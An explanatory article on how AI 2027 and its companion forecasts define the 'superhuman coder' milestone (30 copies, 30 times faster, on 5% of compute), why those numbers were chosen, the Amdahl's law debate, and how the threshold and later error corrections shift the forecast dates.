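# AI 2027's superhuman coder threshold: how many copies, how fast, on how much compute

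## What counts as a superhuman coder

A superhuman coder is a hypothetical AI system that can do any programming job in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster, and with little enough computing power that the company can run many copies at once. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) count a company as having a superhuman coder once 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

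The superhuman coder is a turning point in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published at the same time as the timelines forecast. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over more and more of its research until they surpass humans at every task. In March 2027 OpenBrain's new model, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation where Eli Lifland is a research lead. Lifland wrote the timelines forecast with Nikola Jurkovic, who was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, whose measurements of AI systems the forecast extrapolates. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed their own estimates. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though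 their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone, the automated coder.

Compute means the processing power of AI chips. An AI company divides it among training new models, running experiments, and running finished models for customers and staff. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion study of what follows the milestone, projects that OpenBrain will have the equivalent of about 10 million Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2027. Five per cent of that is equivalent to 500,000 H100s.

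An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, writing and running code as it goes. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that an agent may use several copies of a model at once, in the simplest case by making many attempts in parallel and keeping the best. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and gets a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed, or four copies per coder. A footnote gives roughly eight copies per coder and a compute share of 6%, so the scenario does not match the definition exactly.

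The forecasters mainly gauge progress towards the superhuman coder by time horizon, although the milestone's definition doesn't include one. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on average at 80% of tasks that take skilled humans that long. A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, not how quickly it works. An AI with a one-month horizon might finish a month-long job in an hour or in a year, so Lifland and Jurkovic added their own condition that the AI work at least as quickly and cheaply as the humans.

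### The definition clause by clause

The wording refers to how many coding agents the company could run on 5% of its compute, whether or not it actually gives them that share.

Those agents have to outnumber the company's research engineers, the staff who build and run the code for AI experiments, by 30 to 1. The takeoff forecast has the same sentence with "human researchers" in place of "human research engineers", so a system could meet one definition and fail the other. A laboratory with 200 research engineers and 300 other research staff would need 6,000 agents if only the engineers count, and 15,000 if "researchers" covers everyone. Lifland co-wrote both documents in the same month, and neither explains the change, so it is probably loose phrasing rather than a revision.

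In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the headcount as the number of researchers the company would have had under a 2025 projection that ignores automation. Without that rule, a company that dismissed nine tenths of its engineers would need only a tenth as many agents, so it could reach the milestone through layoffs alone.

Speed means the time taken to finish the task. How fast the AI types or "thinks" matters only as far as it shortens that time. An agent that writes 90 times faster than a person, but has to write three times as much because of false starts, is 30 times faster. An agent no faster than a person at any single step could also qualify in principle, if it split the job among enough copies of itself. Time spent waiting for experiments to run, and other delays unrelated to thinking, do not count against the agent.

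The words "on average" are ambiguous. Suppose two tasks each take the best engineer ten hours, and an agent does one of them 59 times faster and the other at human speed. The mean of the two speed-ups is 30, but the agent takes a little over ten hours to do both tasks, compared with the engineer's twenty, so it is only about twice as fast overall. The definition also says that the tasks take the agents 30 times less time, which fits a comparison of total times better. By that measure, this agent falls far short of the threshold.

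The AI is compared with the best engineer in the company, which makes the threshold higher than it looks. If that engineer works three times as fast as the median colleague, an agent that just qualifies is 90 times as fast as the median. The system must also handle tasks in any researcher's area of expertise or, in the wording of the takeoff forecast, do as well against other top coders with complementary skills. An AI that was faster than everyone at data pipelines but got stuck on low-level chip code would not qualify.

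Which work belongs to the test depends on a division that runs through both forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland split AI software research into two kinds of activity:

- *Experiment implementation* is coding experiments up, running them and monitoring them.
- *Experiment selection* is thinking of experiments, deciding which to do first and working out what the results imply.

The definition covers only implementation. AI 2027 predicts that implementation will be automated sooner because natural examples of code are plentiful and checking whether code works is easier than checking whether a research idea was good.

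Skill at selection is called research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times if only their taste improved. Estimates from eight friends are weak evidence, but they explain why the authors treat taste as a separate and valuable quantity.

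A superhuman coder needs no particular level of research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first one to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but they say explicitly that this is not required. Their expectations are not very settled. A footnote to the same forecast gives roughly the 80th percentile, while a calculation in the takeoff forecast assumes the 25th. Given that spread, leaving taste out of the definition was sensible, since including it would have made it unclear whether the milestone was mainly about coding.

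### Hard cases

The cases that follow are illustrations with invented figures, unless a source is named.

Whether a model counts as a superhuman coder depends partly on how many research engineers the company has, because the threshold requires 30 agents per engineer. Suppose two companies have the same model and the same amount of compute, and each can run 10,000 agents on 5% of that compute, all 30 times faster than its best engineer. The model qualifies at the company with 200 research engineers, which needs 6,000 agents, but not at the one with 1,000, which needs 30,000.

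A little algebra shows what the condition on numbers amounts to. Let C be the company's total compute, c the compute that one sufficiently fast agent uses, and N the number of research engineers. The company passes if

0.05 × C ÷ c ≥ 30 × N, which is the same as C ÷ N ≥ 600 × c.

So the company must own at least 600 times as much compute per engineer as one agent uses. The smaller company has 1,000 times as much and the larger one 200 times. The larger company could reach the threshold with its existing model by tripling its compute with the same number of engineers, or by cutting the compute each agent uses to a third. Whether a model counts as a superhuman coder therefore depends on how much compute the company has and how many engineers it employs, as well as on what the model can do.

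With more money and chips, a company can add copies more easily than it can make each copy faster. Suppose a company can run 100 agents per engineer, each ten times faster than its best engineer. The product is 1,000, more than the 900 that 30 times 30 gives, but the company misses the threshold because it has to meet the copy and speed requirements separately. It might meet both by grouping its agents into teams that share a task, because a team of copies can count as a single agent. Whether that works depends on how well the tasks divide.

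A model that codes without errors in every area, but at the speed and cost of the best human engineer, would not count as a superhuman coder. It would be too slow by a factor of 30 and almost certainly too expensive. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026, so a 5% share would be $2 billion a year. If a top engineer costs $1 million a year, that pays for 2,000 agents. At the required 30 agents per research engineer, this is enough for a company with about 66 research engineers. One of the two models in the timelines forecast accordingly treats cost and speed as a separate gap, which remains after the AI can already do the work.

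An AI can also miss the speed condition because of a small amount of work it cannot speed up. Suppose a job takes the best engineer 100 hours, and the AI can do five hours of that work no faster. Even if the other 95 hours shrink to nothing, the job still takes five hours, which is a 20-fold speedup. A 30-fold speedup requires finishing the whole job in three hours and twenty minutes, so at most about 3.3% of the original time can be work the AI cannot speed up. In practice the limit is lower, because the rest of the work takes some time too. If two hours are fixed, the agent has an hour and twenty minutes to do the other 98 hours of work, so it must do that work more than 70 times faster.

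Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that nobody can accelerate limits the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject a common use of this law against their forecasts. Critics argue that if AI does not help with an activity that takes up 10% of researchers' time, AI research cannot go more than ten times faster. In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in implementing them, which takes half of researchers' time. Research could still more than double in pace, because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

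The reply works well for research as a whole, where better choices can make up for slow steps, but less well for the coding threshold. The threshold concerns how long an agent takes to finish a given task, so the agent can beat the cap only by finding a way around the slow step. How much a slow step matters depends on what kind it is. Waiting for a training run is exempt, and Lifland and Jurkovic think AIs can probably work around delays such as compiling, the conversion of code into a form the machine can run. The definition does not settle how to classify time spent waiting for a busy colleague to explain what the code was supposed to do.

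### Writing most of the code, and doing all of the research

A superhuman coder has to handle coding tasks from beginning to end, including debugging. The share of a company's code that AI writes, which is often used to measure AI's part in programming, doesn't show whether AI can do this. A company could report 95% and still be far from the threshold. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's day and an AI does all of it instantly, the engineer gets through only twice as much work, because deciding what the code should do and finding out why it fails take as long as before. The share of code also doesn't show how many agents the company can afford to run.

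Kokotajlo and Lifland set a higher threshold, the superhuman AI researcher, for automating AI research as a whole. This system can do the job of the best human AI researcher, also 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents, and has enough variety of expertise to match other top researchers whose skills are different. Coding is part of that job, so the superhuman coder cannot come later. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the two arrive together because coding is the last skill missing. Otherwise, their median guess is that human researchers without AI help, on a fixed stock of chips, would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher.

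Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make the coding part of a project about 100 times faster. By definition, the speedup is at least 30 times, and they assume more because of the extra copies and because every copy is as good as the best human. They estimate that overall software progress would be only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and choose what to try next. Most of that gain would come from using scarce compute better. For instance, a company could temporarily give all its chips to its most important project, since that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code.

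In the scenario the figure is slightly lower, with Agent-3 making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress four times faster. *AI 2027* converts this to roughly a doubling of overall AI progress, because about half of that progress has historically come from adding compute. OpenBrain's human engineers no longer compete with Agent-3 at coding, but they stay on to manage its copies and supply the research taste it lacks.

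## Why 30 copies, 30 times the speed and 5% of compute

### The 5% share

Of the three numbers in the definition, only the 5% has a stated source. Lifland and Jurkovic explain in a footnote that it is roughly the share of compute they expect a company to be spending on research agents when it reaches the milestone. They took it from another supplement to the scenario. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects how the leading AI company will divide its chips among its activities up to the end of 2027:

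| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The 1% for 2024 covers staff using their company's own models, which Dean estimates at about 16 minutes of generated text per employee per day. The share reaches 6% in early 2027 and stays there, because a larger share would give the company more research labour than it could use and leave too few chips for experiments. Experiments get 14% when the superhuman coder arrives and don't reach 35% until the end of the year, when the company has far more capable AIs.

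Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", so the 5% is a rounded guess about a future budget. Without a cap, a company could pass the test by assuming it had switched off all its experiments to free up compute. Raising the cap to 10% would halve the compute per engineer that a company needs to qualify.

### What the chips could run

Dean has more confidence in the next part of the forecast, which estimates how many copies could run on the agents' share of compute, and how fast. The limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read stored data. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the whole model and the stored data about the text so far. If it serves hundreds of copies at once, one read of the model serves them all, but each copy runs slowly. Serving a few copies, with the model spread over several chips, makes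 each one fast but wastes much of the chips' capacity.

Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 chips of a type that the company might design for itself by 2027, which together would have the processing power of 100,000 H100s. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but runs only 1/440 as many copies, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

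The tradeoffs between these extremes are much better. For early 2027, Dean projects 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, on 6% of the company's compute. Each copy is five times as fast as in the slowest arrangement, yet total output per chip is only about 13% lower. Dean estimates the average speed at around 20 times human thinking speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume fewer and faster copies. They have 200,000, the same number as Agent-3 has in the scenario, each running at about 400 tokens per second. Total output per H100-equivalent is about the same as in Dean's figures, at 160 to 170 tokens per second. However, they assume a company with 10 million H100-equivalents, which is close to Dean's average for 2027 but more than his 7 million for the first quarter, when the milestone arrives. Their copies amount to 50,000 agents, enough to satisfy the 30-to-1 rule for a company with up to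 about 1,670 research engineers.

### Where the two 30s come from

The authors do not seem to have explained why both multipliers are 30. Lifland restates them in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a long AXRP podcast interview, but gives no reason. He imagines the company's human coders working without AI, with 30 copies of each, all sped up 30 times. In his version, a superhuman coder is an AI workforce that the company would value as highly as that one. This is looser than the written definition, which compares every agent with the company's best engineer.

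An earlier survey used the same two numbers. In March 2024, researchers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the answers in their takeoff forecast, but say the resemblance to their own milestone is a coincidence.

The speed figure might also come from the hardware estimates. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which makes human speed ten words per second. A token is usually counted as three quarters of a word, so 400 tokens per second is 300 words per second, or 30 times human speed. None of the authors says they chose the number this way, and it may simply be a round figure that they thought the chips could support.

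### Why speed counts for more than copies

Multiplying 30 copies by 30 times the speed gives 900 engineers' worth of work for every engineer the company employs. This counts one agent at 30 times normal speed as equal to 30 agents at normal speed, which undervalues the faster agent.

Suppose a job has 30 steps, each taking an engineer a day. If the steps are independent, 30 engineers finish in one day, and so does one engineer who works 30 times as fast. But if each step depends on the one before, the 30 engineers need 30 days, while the fast engineer still needs only one. The fast engineer also doesn't have to brief anyone or merge anyone else's code. Extra speed is therefore at least as useful as the same multiple of extra workers, except when the work consists of waiting for something like a training run.

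In a correction added in December 2025, Lifland allowed for this by squaring the speed. The result is in parallel-equivalent labour, the number of ordinary-speed workers who would be equally useful. An agent 30 times as fast counts as 900 of these workers, and 30 such agents per engineer count as 30 × 30² = 27,000. In an example from the correction, the price of a token falls 30-fold and models also generate tokens twice as fast. Each copy then uses tokens twice as fast, so the company can afford 15 times as many copies instead of 30. The total gain is 15 × 2² = 60.

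Lifland assumes the exponent of 2 without deriving it, but the takeoff forecast contains a rough check. To estimate the effect of automating all research, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that making everyone 30 times faster would speed up software progress about seven times, and that adding 30 times as many workers would then triple that speedup. The sevenfold figure allows for a shortage of compute, since people who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers had given a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute.

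If every doubling of the workforce helps by the same proportion, and 30 times the workers give a factor of three, a factor of seven would take about 400 times the workers. A 30-fold gain in speed is then equivalent to about 400 times the workers, which is less than the 900 that squaring gives but far more than 30. The implied exponent is about 1.8. It rests on six answers and much guesswork, so it does little more than show that the two estimates are compatible.

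The exponent on speed affects how a company should run its agents. Multiplying the number of copies by speed makes Dean's slow arrangement of 440,000 copies worth about 15 times as much as the fast one of 1,000. Squaring speed first makes the fast arrangement worth twice as much as the slow one, and Dean's intermediate choice better than both.

### From coding 100 times faster to progress five times faster

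The threshold is the point where writing code takes up a negligible part of a research project. Amdahl's law gives a quick test of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that coding 100 times faster would make AI software progress about five times faster.

Suppose coding takes up a share *p* of the research loop and becomes 100 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The overall speedup is then

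1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 100).

For this to equal 5, *p* has to be about 0.81, so coding would have to fill 81% of the loop.

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't claim that coding takes up 81% of the loop, and their argument doesn't depend on it. They describe a company whose chips are almost always busy, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code. Faster coding cannot get many more experiments out of chips that are already in use. The fivefold gain has to come from learning more per hour of chip time, and their breakdown is mostly a list of ways to do that:

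| Change | Estimated effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Losing less compute to bugs, idle chips and runs that nobody stops | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing richer experiments, for example with more variables | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Shared blind spots, because the agents are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 times |

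Together these give 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10.

The first and largest item depends on coding being almost instant. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a team that normally gets 20% of the company's compute. If the team got all of the compute today, it would have five times the chips but go only about 1.5 times faster, because it would still spend so long writing code. They think that with superhuman coders, the extra compute would make it about five times faster.

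Their figure of 1.5 implies that such a team now spends about 42% of its time waiting for computation and 58% on everything else. If everything else is coding, and coding becomes 100 times faster, the extra chips make the team 4.7 times faster, close to their estimate. But suppose the team spends 10 of those 58 percentage points thinking about results and discussing what to do next, which a superhuman coder might not speed up. The gain from the extra chips then drops to 2.8 times. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to small amounts of remaining human work.

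The exact speed of the coder matters much less. With the same 58% share and no change in the team's chips, coding ten times faster makes the team 2.1 times as fast overall, compared with 2.3 times at 30 and 2.4 times at 100. The gain doesn't jump at 30, and most of the time saved on a project comes at much lower speeds. Further speed and extra copies can still let the team give its work more attention, for example by having an agent watch every experiment overnight and stop the ones that have gone wrong.

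Kokotajlo and Lifland round the 5.8 down to 5 and call the result a guess. They say the speedup could be higher, because superhuman coders would also help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, or lower, because unknown bottlenecks might appear. They distrust the method because it gave a speedup of 417 when they extended it to the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24 for the researcher, and they settled on 25.

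The five employees surveyed in 2024 also gave estimates for separate factors that multiplied to more than their direct estimates of the overall speedup, about 14 compared with an average of about 5. If multiplying factors exaggerates the superhuman coder's effect to the same degree, the 5.8 figure should be about 2.

For the timelines forecast, published in the same month, Jurkovic estimated the speedup from a superhuman coder at 5.5, with an 80% range of 2 to 20, and Lifland estimated it at 8.5, with a range of 2.5 to 40. Lifland later told AXRP that in the group's newer model even unlimited coding labour gives a speedup of only about 15, because experiment compute and research taste become the limits.

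### The Amdahl's law objection

The best-known challenge to these speedups is *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by the blogger behind Second Thoughts. It argues that very large speedups are possible only if AI accelerates practically every part of the work. Besides coding, developing a model involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others.

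Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler form of the objection with their imaginary AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but cannot implement them. The blogger replies that this example treats progress as the product of two factors, when real research has many parts and strength in one cannot always make up for weakness in another. The blogger adds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which will probably arrive after coding. That is a good reason not to use the example to defend the superhuman coder, because the definition of a superhuman coder requires no research taste.

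In the comments, the blogger gave a numerical example of the argument. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no real help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, however good the AI is at the rest.

One reply relied on the figures of 30 copies and 30 times the speed, which also apply to the superhuman AI researcher. It argued that even if such an AI is only as good as a human at the ten difficult activities and extra copies don't help with them, it still does them 30 times faster, so the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. The blogger accepted this for work where speed helps, but pointed out that many fast agents that choose experiments badly may not be worth much.

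Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the blogger had misread the milestones. He read each one as describing the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman coder must outdo all research engineers at every pure engineering task. One of the forecast's authors thought this slightly too strong and would allow an AI to be a little worse than humans at a few activities. Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt's main argument and said the forecast already accounted for such bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty.

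In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the blogger withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once an AI had reached each milestone. But milestones broad enough to avoid that limit may take longer to reach. Lifland had argued in the comments that coding tasks lasting months are often vague and hard to check along the way, so he expected AI to automate coding not long before other kinds of fuzzy work. The blogger concluded that a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general human-level AI, and that it would have to be built without a superhuman coder's help. The blogger still doubted that a company could achieve AI 2027's projected speedups with a roughly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts.

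Nobody in these exchanges objected to 30 copies, 30 times the speed or 5% of compute. The participants disagreed about how long an AI that met such a standard would take to build, and how much it would then speed up research. The blogger conceded more than necessary about the speedup. Greenblatt's reading answers the objection for the superhuman AI researcher, which by definition can do the whole research job. But a superhuman coder has to master only the engineering, so people may still be doing the rest at their old speed. Even a commenter who defended the larger speedups agreed that the point about varied tasks applies to the superhuman coder, but doubted that it changed the forecast much.

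*When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by the same blogger on Second Thoughts, returns to the fivefold figure. It argues that going five times faster would require either automating much more than 80% of AI research and development, since progress also depends on chips and data, or some other advantage, such as better research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer is the better use of chips in their breakdown, which so far rests on their own estimates. A company could meet every condition in the definition and still only double the speed of its research.

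## How the threshold sets the forecast dates

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Each model estimates how long AI will take to do a company's coding at roughly human cost and speed, then adds the time it will need to become fast and cheap enough to meet the threshold's two 30x requirements. The forecasters gave a range for most of their estimates, and a simulation drew from those ranges many times to produce a spread of dates.

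### Extending the trend in time horizons

The simpler model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute time horizon at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but only 3.5 months from 2024 onward.

Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed is 10 years of human work, while Jurkovic's is 1.5 months. Lifland thinks six months would be enough if the tasks were real and the human times came from the company's best people. He raises this to 10 years because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because METR timed competent people who were often new to the code. On METR's code repositories, such people took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's staff. Jurkovic points out that the people METR timed had a horizon of about 90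 minutes by the same measure, so an AI might overtake humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reaches 10 years.

At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months takes about 10 doublings, and getting to Lifland's 10 years takes about 16. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, that is about 45 and 73 months. But Lifland gives steady doubling only a 45% chance. He gives another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that get slower. With superexponential growth, the two requirements would take about 29 and 37 months.

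The model then adds about four months for cost and speed, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. All these are months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the calendar time is shorter because AI is expected to speed up AI research. With Lifland's estimates, the simulation fitted roughly 60 months of progress into the 28 months from April 2025 to August 2027.

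### From a benchmark to a real company

Lifland puts significantly more weight on the other model, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR, such as writing a script to train a model. The forecasters count the benchmark as saturated when an AI scores 1.5, about what they think the best human would get with eight hours per problem. At the time, the top AI score was about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but the forecasters used their judgement to adjust that date. Lifland's 80% range for saturation was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

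RE-Bench problems are small and self-contained, and they come with a score that an AI can check its work against. The forecasters listed what an AI that had mastered them would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate each gap would take to close:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take humans about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
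| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Cost and speed account for 16% of Lifland's total and 18% of each of the other totals. These shares are only approximate, because most of the gaps have a long tail on the slow side (Lifland's 80% range for cost and speed is 1 to 48 months), which generally makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians.

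FutureSearch's forecasters predicted later dates mainly for reasons unrelated to the threshold's 30x figures. They thought AIs would take three times as long to learn to work without ready-made tests as Lifland predicted, and six times as long as Jurkovic predicted. They doubted that AIs would soon plan well without easy-to-get feedback, and noted that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores about ten times as often as human experts had.

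### The forecasts of April and May 2025

Each entry gives the median year, with the 80% range in brackets. Only Lifland updated the models in May.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Time-horizon extension, May | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
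| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
| All things considered, April | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row gives the forecasters' own judgement after allowing for what the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. All three chose later dates than their models produced. FutureSearch moved its date almost two years later, from January 2032 to November 2033, according to its *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*.

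The distributions have long tails, so the most likely year comes well before the median. In April, Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model had a median of December 2028, but its most likely year was 2027.

### How much the two 30s matter

Lifland based the 6.9 months on trends in the price of AI. Epoch AI, a research group, had found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 per year. On RE-Bench, the cost of matching an earlier result had fallen about tenfold in four months. Lifland calculated how long a 30-fold fall in cost would take at rates like these, then widened the range to account for uncertainty.

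In the December 2025 correction, he said he should have reasoned about speed and copies instead of speed and cost. Suppose a company can afford one agent per engineer, each working at human speed. If the agents become 30 times faster, each task costs a thirtieth as much, but an hour of an agent's time costs the same. The company now meets the speed condition, but it can still afford only one agent per engineer, not the 30 copies it needs.

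Measured in parallel-equivalent labour, the threshold is a 27,000-fold increase, and the time needed is

years = log(copies × speed²) ÷ log(yearly growth in parallel-equivalent labour).

Over four months, AIs came to need a tenth as many tokens to get the same result on RE-Bench. That makes each agent ten times faster and multiplies labour by 100, or by a million over a year at that rate. Lifland reads the Epoch data as a 60-fold gain in nine months, or about 235-fold a year. Reaching the threshold then takes 0.74 years on the RE-Bench trend and 1.87 years on the Epoch trend, compared with his original estimate of 0.58 years.

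The same formula shows what other thresholds would have done to the forecast:

| Copies per engineer and speed | Parallel-equivalent labour | Years on the RE-Bench trend | Years on the Epoch trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 30 and 30 | 27,000 | 0.74 | 1.87 |
| 100 and 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Raising both the number of copies and the speed multiple from 10 to 100 requires a thousand times as much labour, but delays the milestone by only 6 to 15 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The calendar delay would be shorter if AI were already speeding up research. Cutting only the number of copies from 30 to 10 brings the milestone forward by one to two and a half months, and cutting only the speed multiple from 30 to 10 brings it forward by twice that. Doubling the compute share to 10% brings it forward by roughly three to seven weeks.

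The choice of trend matters about as much as the choice of threshold. With the threshold set at 30 for both copies and speed, the two trends give dates more than a year apart. The faster trend comes from comparing two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Lifland thought the jump between them was unusually large.

The required time horizon has a much bigger effect. The date depends on its logarithm too, but each doubling takes 4.5 months, whereas parallel-equivalent labour doubles in 0.6 to 1.5 months. The forecasters also disagree much more about the horizon. Lifland's median of 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months, a difference of 28 months if doublings are steady. Lifland's 80% range, from one month to 1,200 years, covers more than five years of steady doubling. On the superexponential path, the gap between the two medians shrinks to about eight months.

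In 2026 Lifland told Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to count as a superhuman coder. He named this and the shape of the superexponential curve as the biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons.

### Errors and corrections

Lifland's May 2025 update, which followed suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson, delayed the median by 18 months in the time-horizon model and 15 months in benchmarks-and-gaps. Most of the delay came from accounting for diminishing returns. The April version assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. But the easiest improvements come first, so the same effort achieves less over time. Correcting for this delayed one model's median by 13 months and the other's by 8.

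Lifland also changed how superexponential growth begins. The updated models give it a chance of starting that rises as horizons lengthen, rather than a fixed chance of starting immediately. This added five months to the time-horizon model's median and took one month off the benchmarks-and-gaps median. Slower growth in the research workforce added four months to the benchmarks-and-gaps median, and the remaining changes moved either median by three months at most.

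A programming error had also made AI's help with research grow too quickly. In Lifland's version, the multiplier on the pace of AI software progress rises from about 1.1 to 8.5, the value he expected from a superhuman coder. He meant the gain above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead grew the whole multiplier exponentially, which gives 3.06. Fixing this delays the median by about nine months.

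A June 2025 critique by titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, brought the error to light. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025) reports that all the fixes together move Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. That 27-month shift is larger than the difference between setting both 30s to 10 and setting both to 100.

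### titotal's critique of the curve

titotal's objections are to the path that leads to the threshold. They would apply just as much if the definition required 10 copies or 100.

The main target is the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, then even infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

After 45 months of progress at the 2024 rate, the time horizon becomes infinite regardless of where it started. An AI with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

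In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The difficulty of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI would start further back on the same curve. That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on the 10% figure, which Lifland told Filan he had set crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months. At 30% less, it would take only 15 months.

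Lifland later tested the figure against his own intuitions by estimating how much harder some jumps in time horizon are than others, without looking at what his answers implied. His comparison of jumps of hours with jumps of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. By his judgement, then, the curve speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

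Lifland and Kokotajlo give two reasons to expect superexponential growth in time horizons. One is that an AI far better than humans at coding should succeed at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point. The other is that long tasks depend mostly on skills that carry over from one task to another, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Lengthening the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less new ability than lengthening it from one minute to two.

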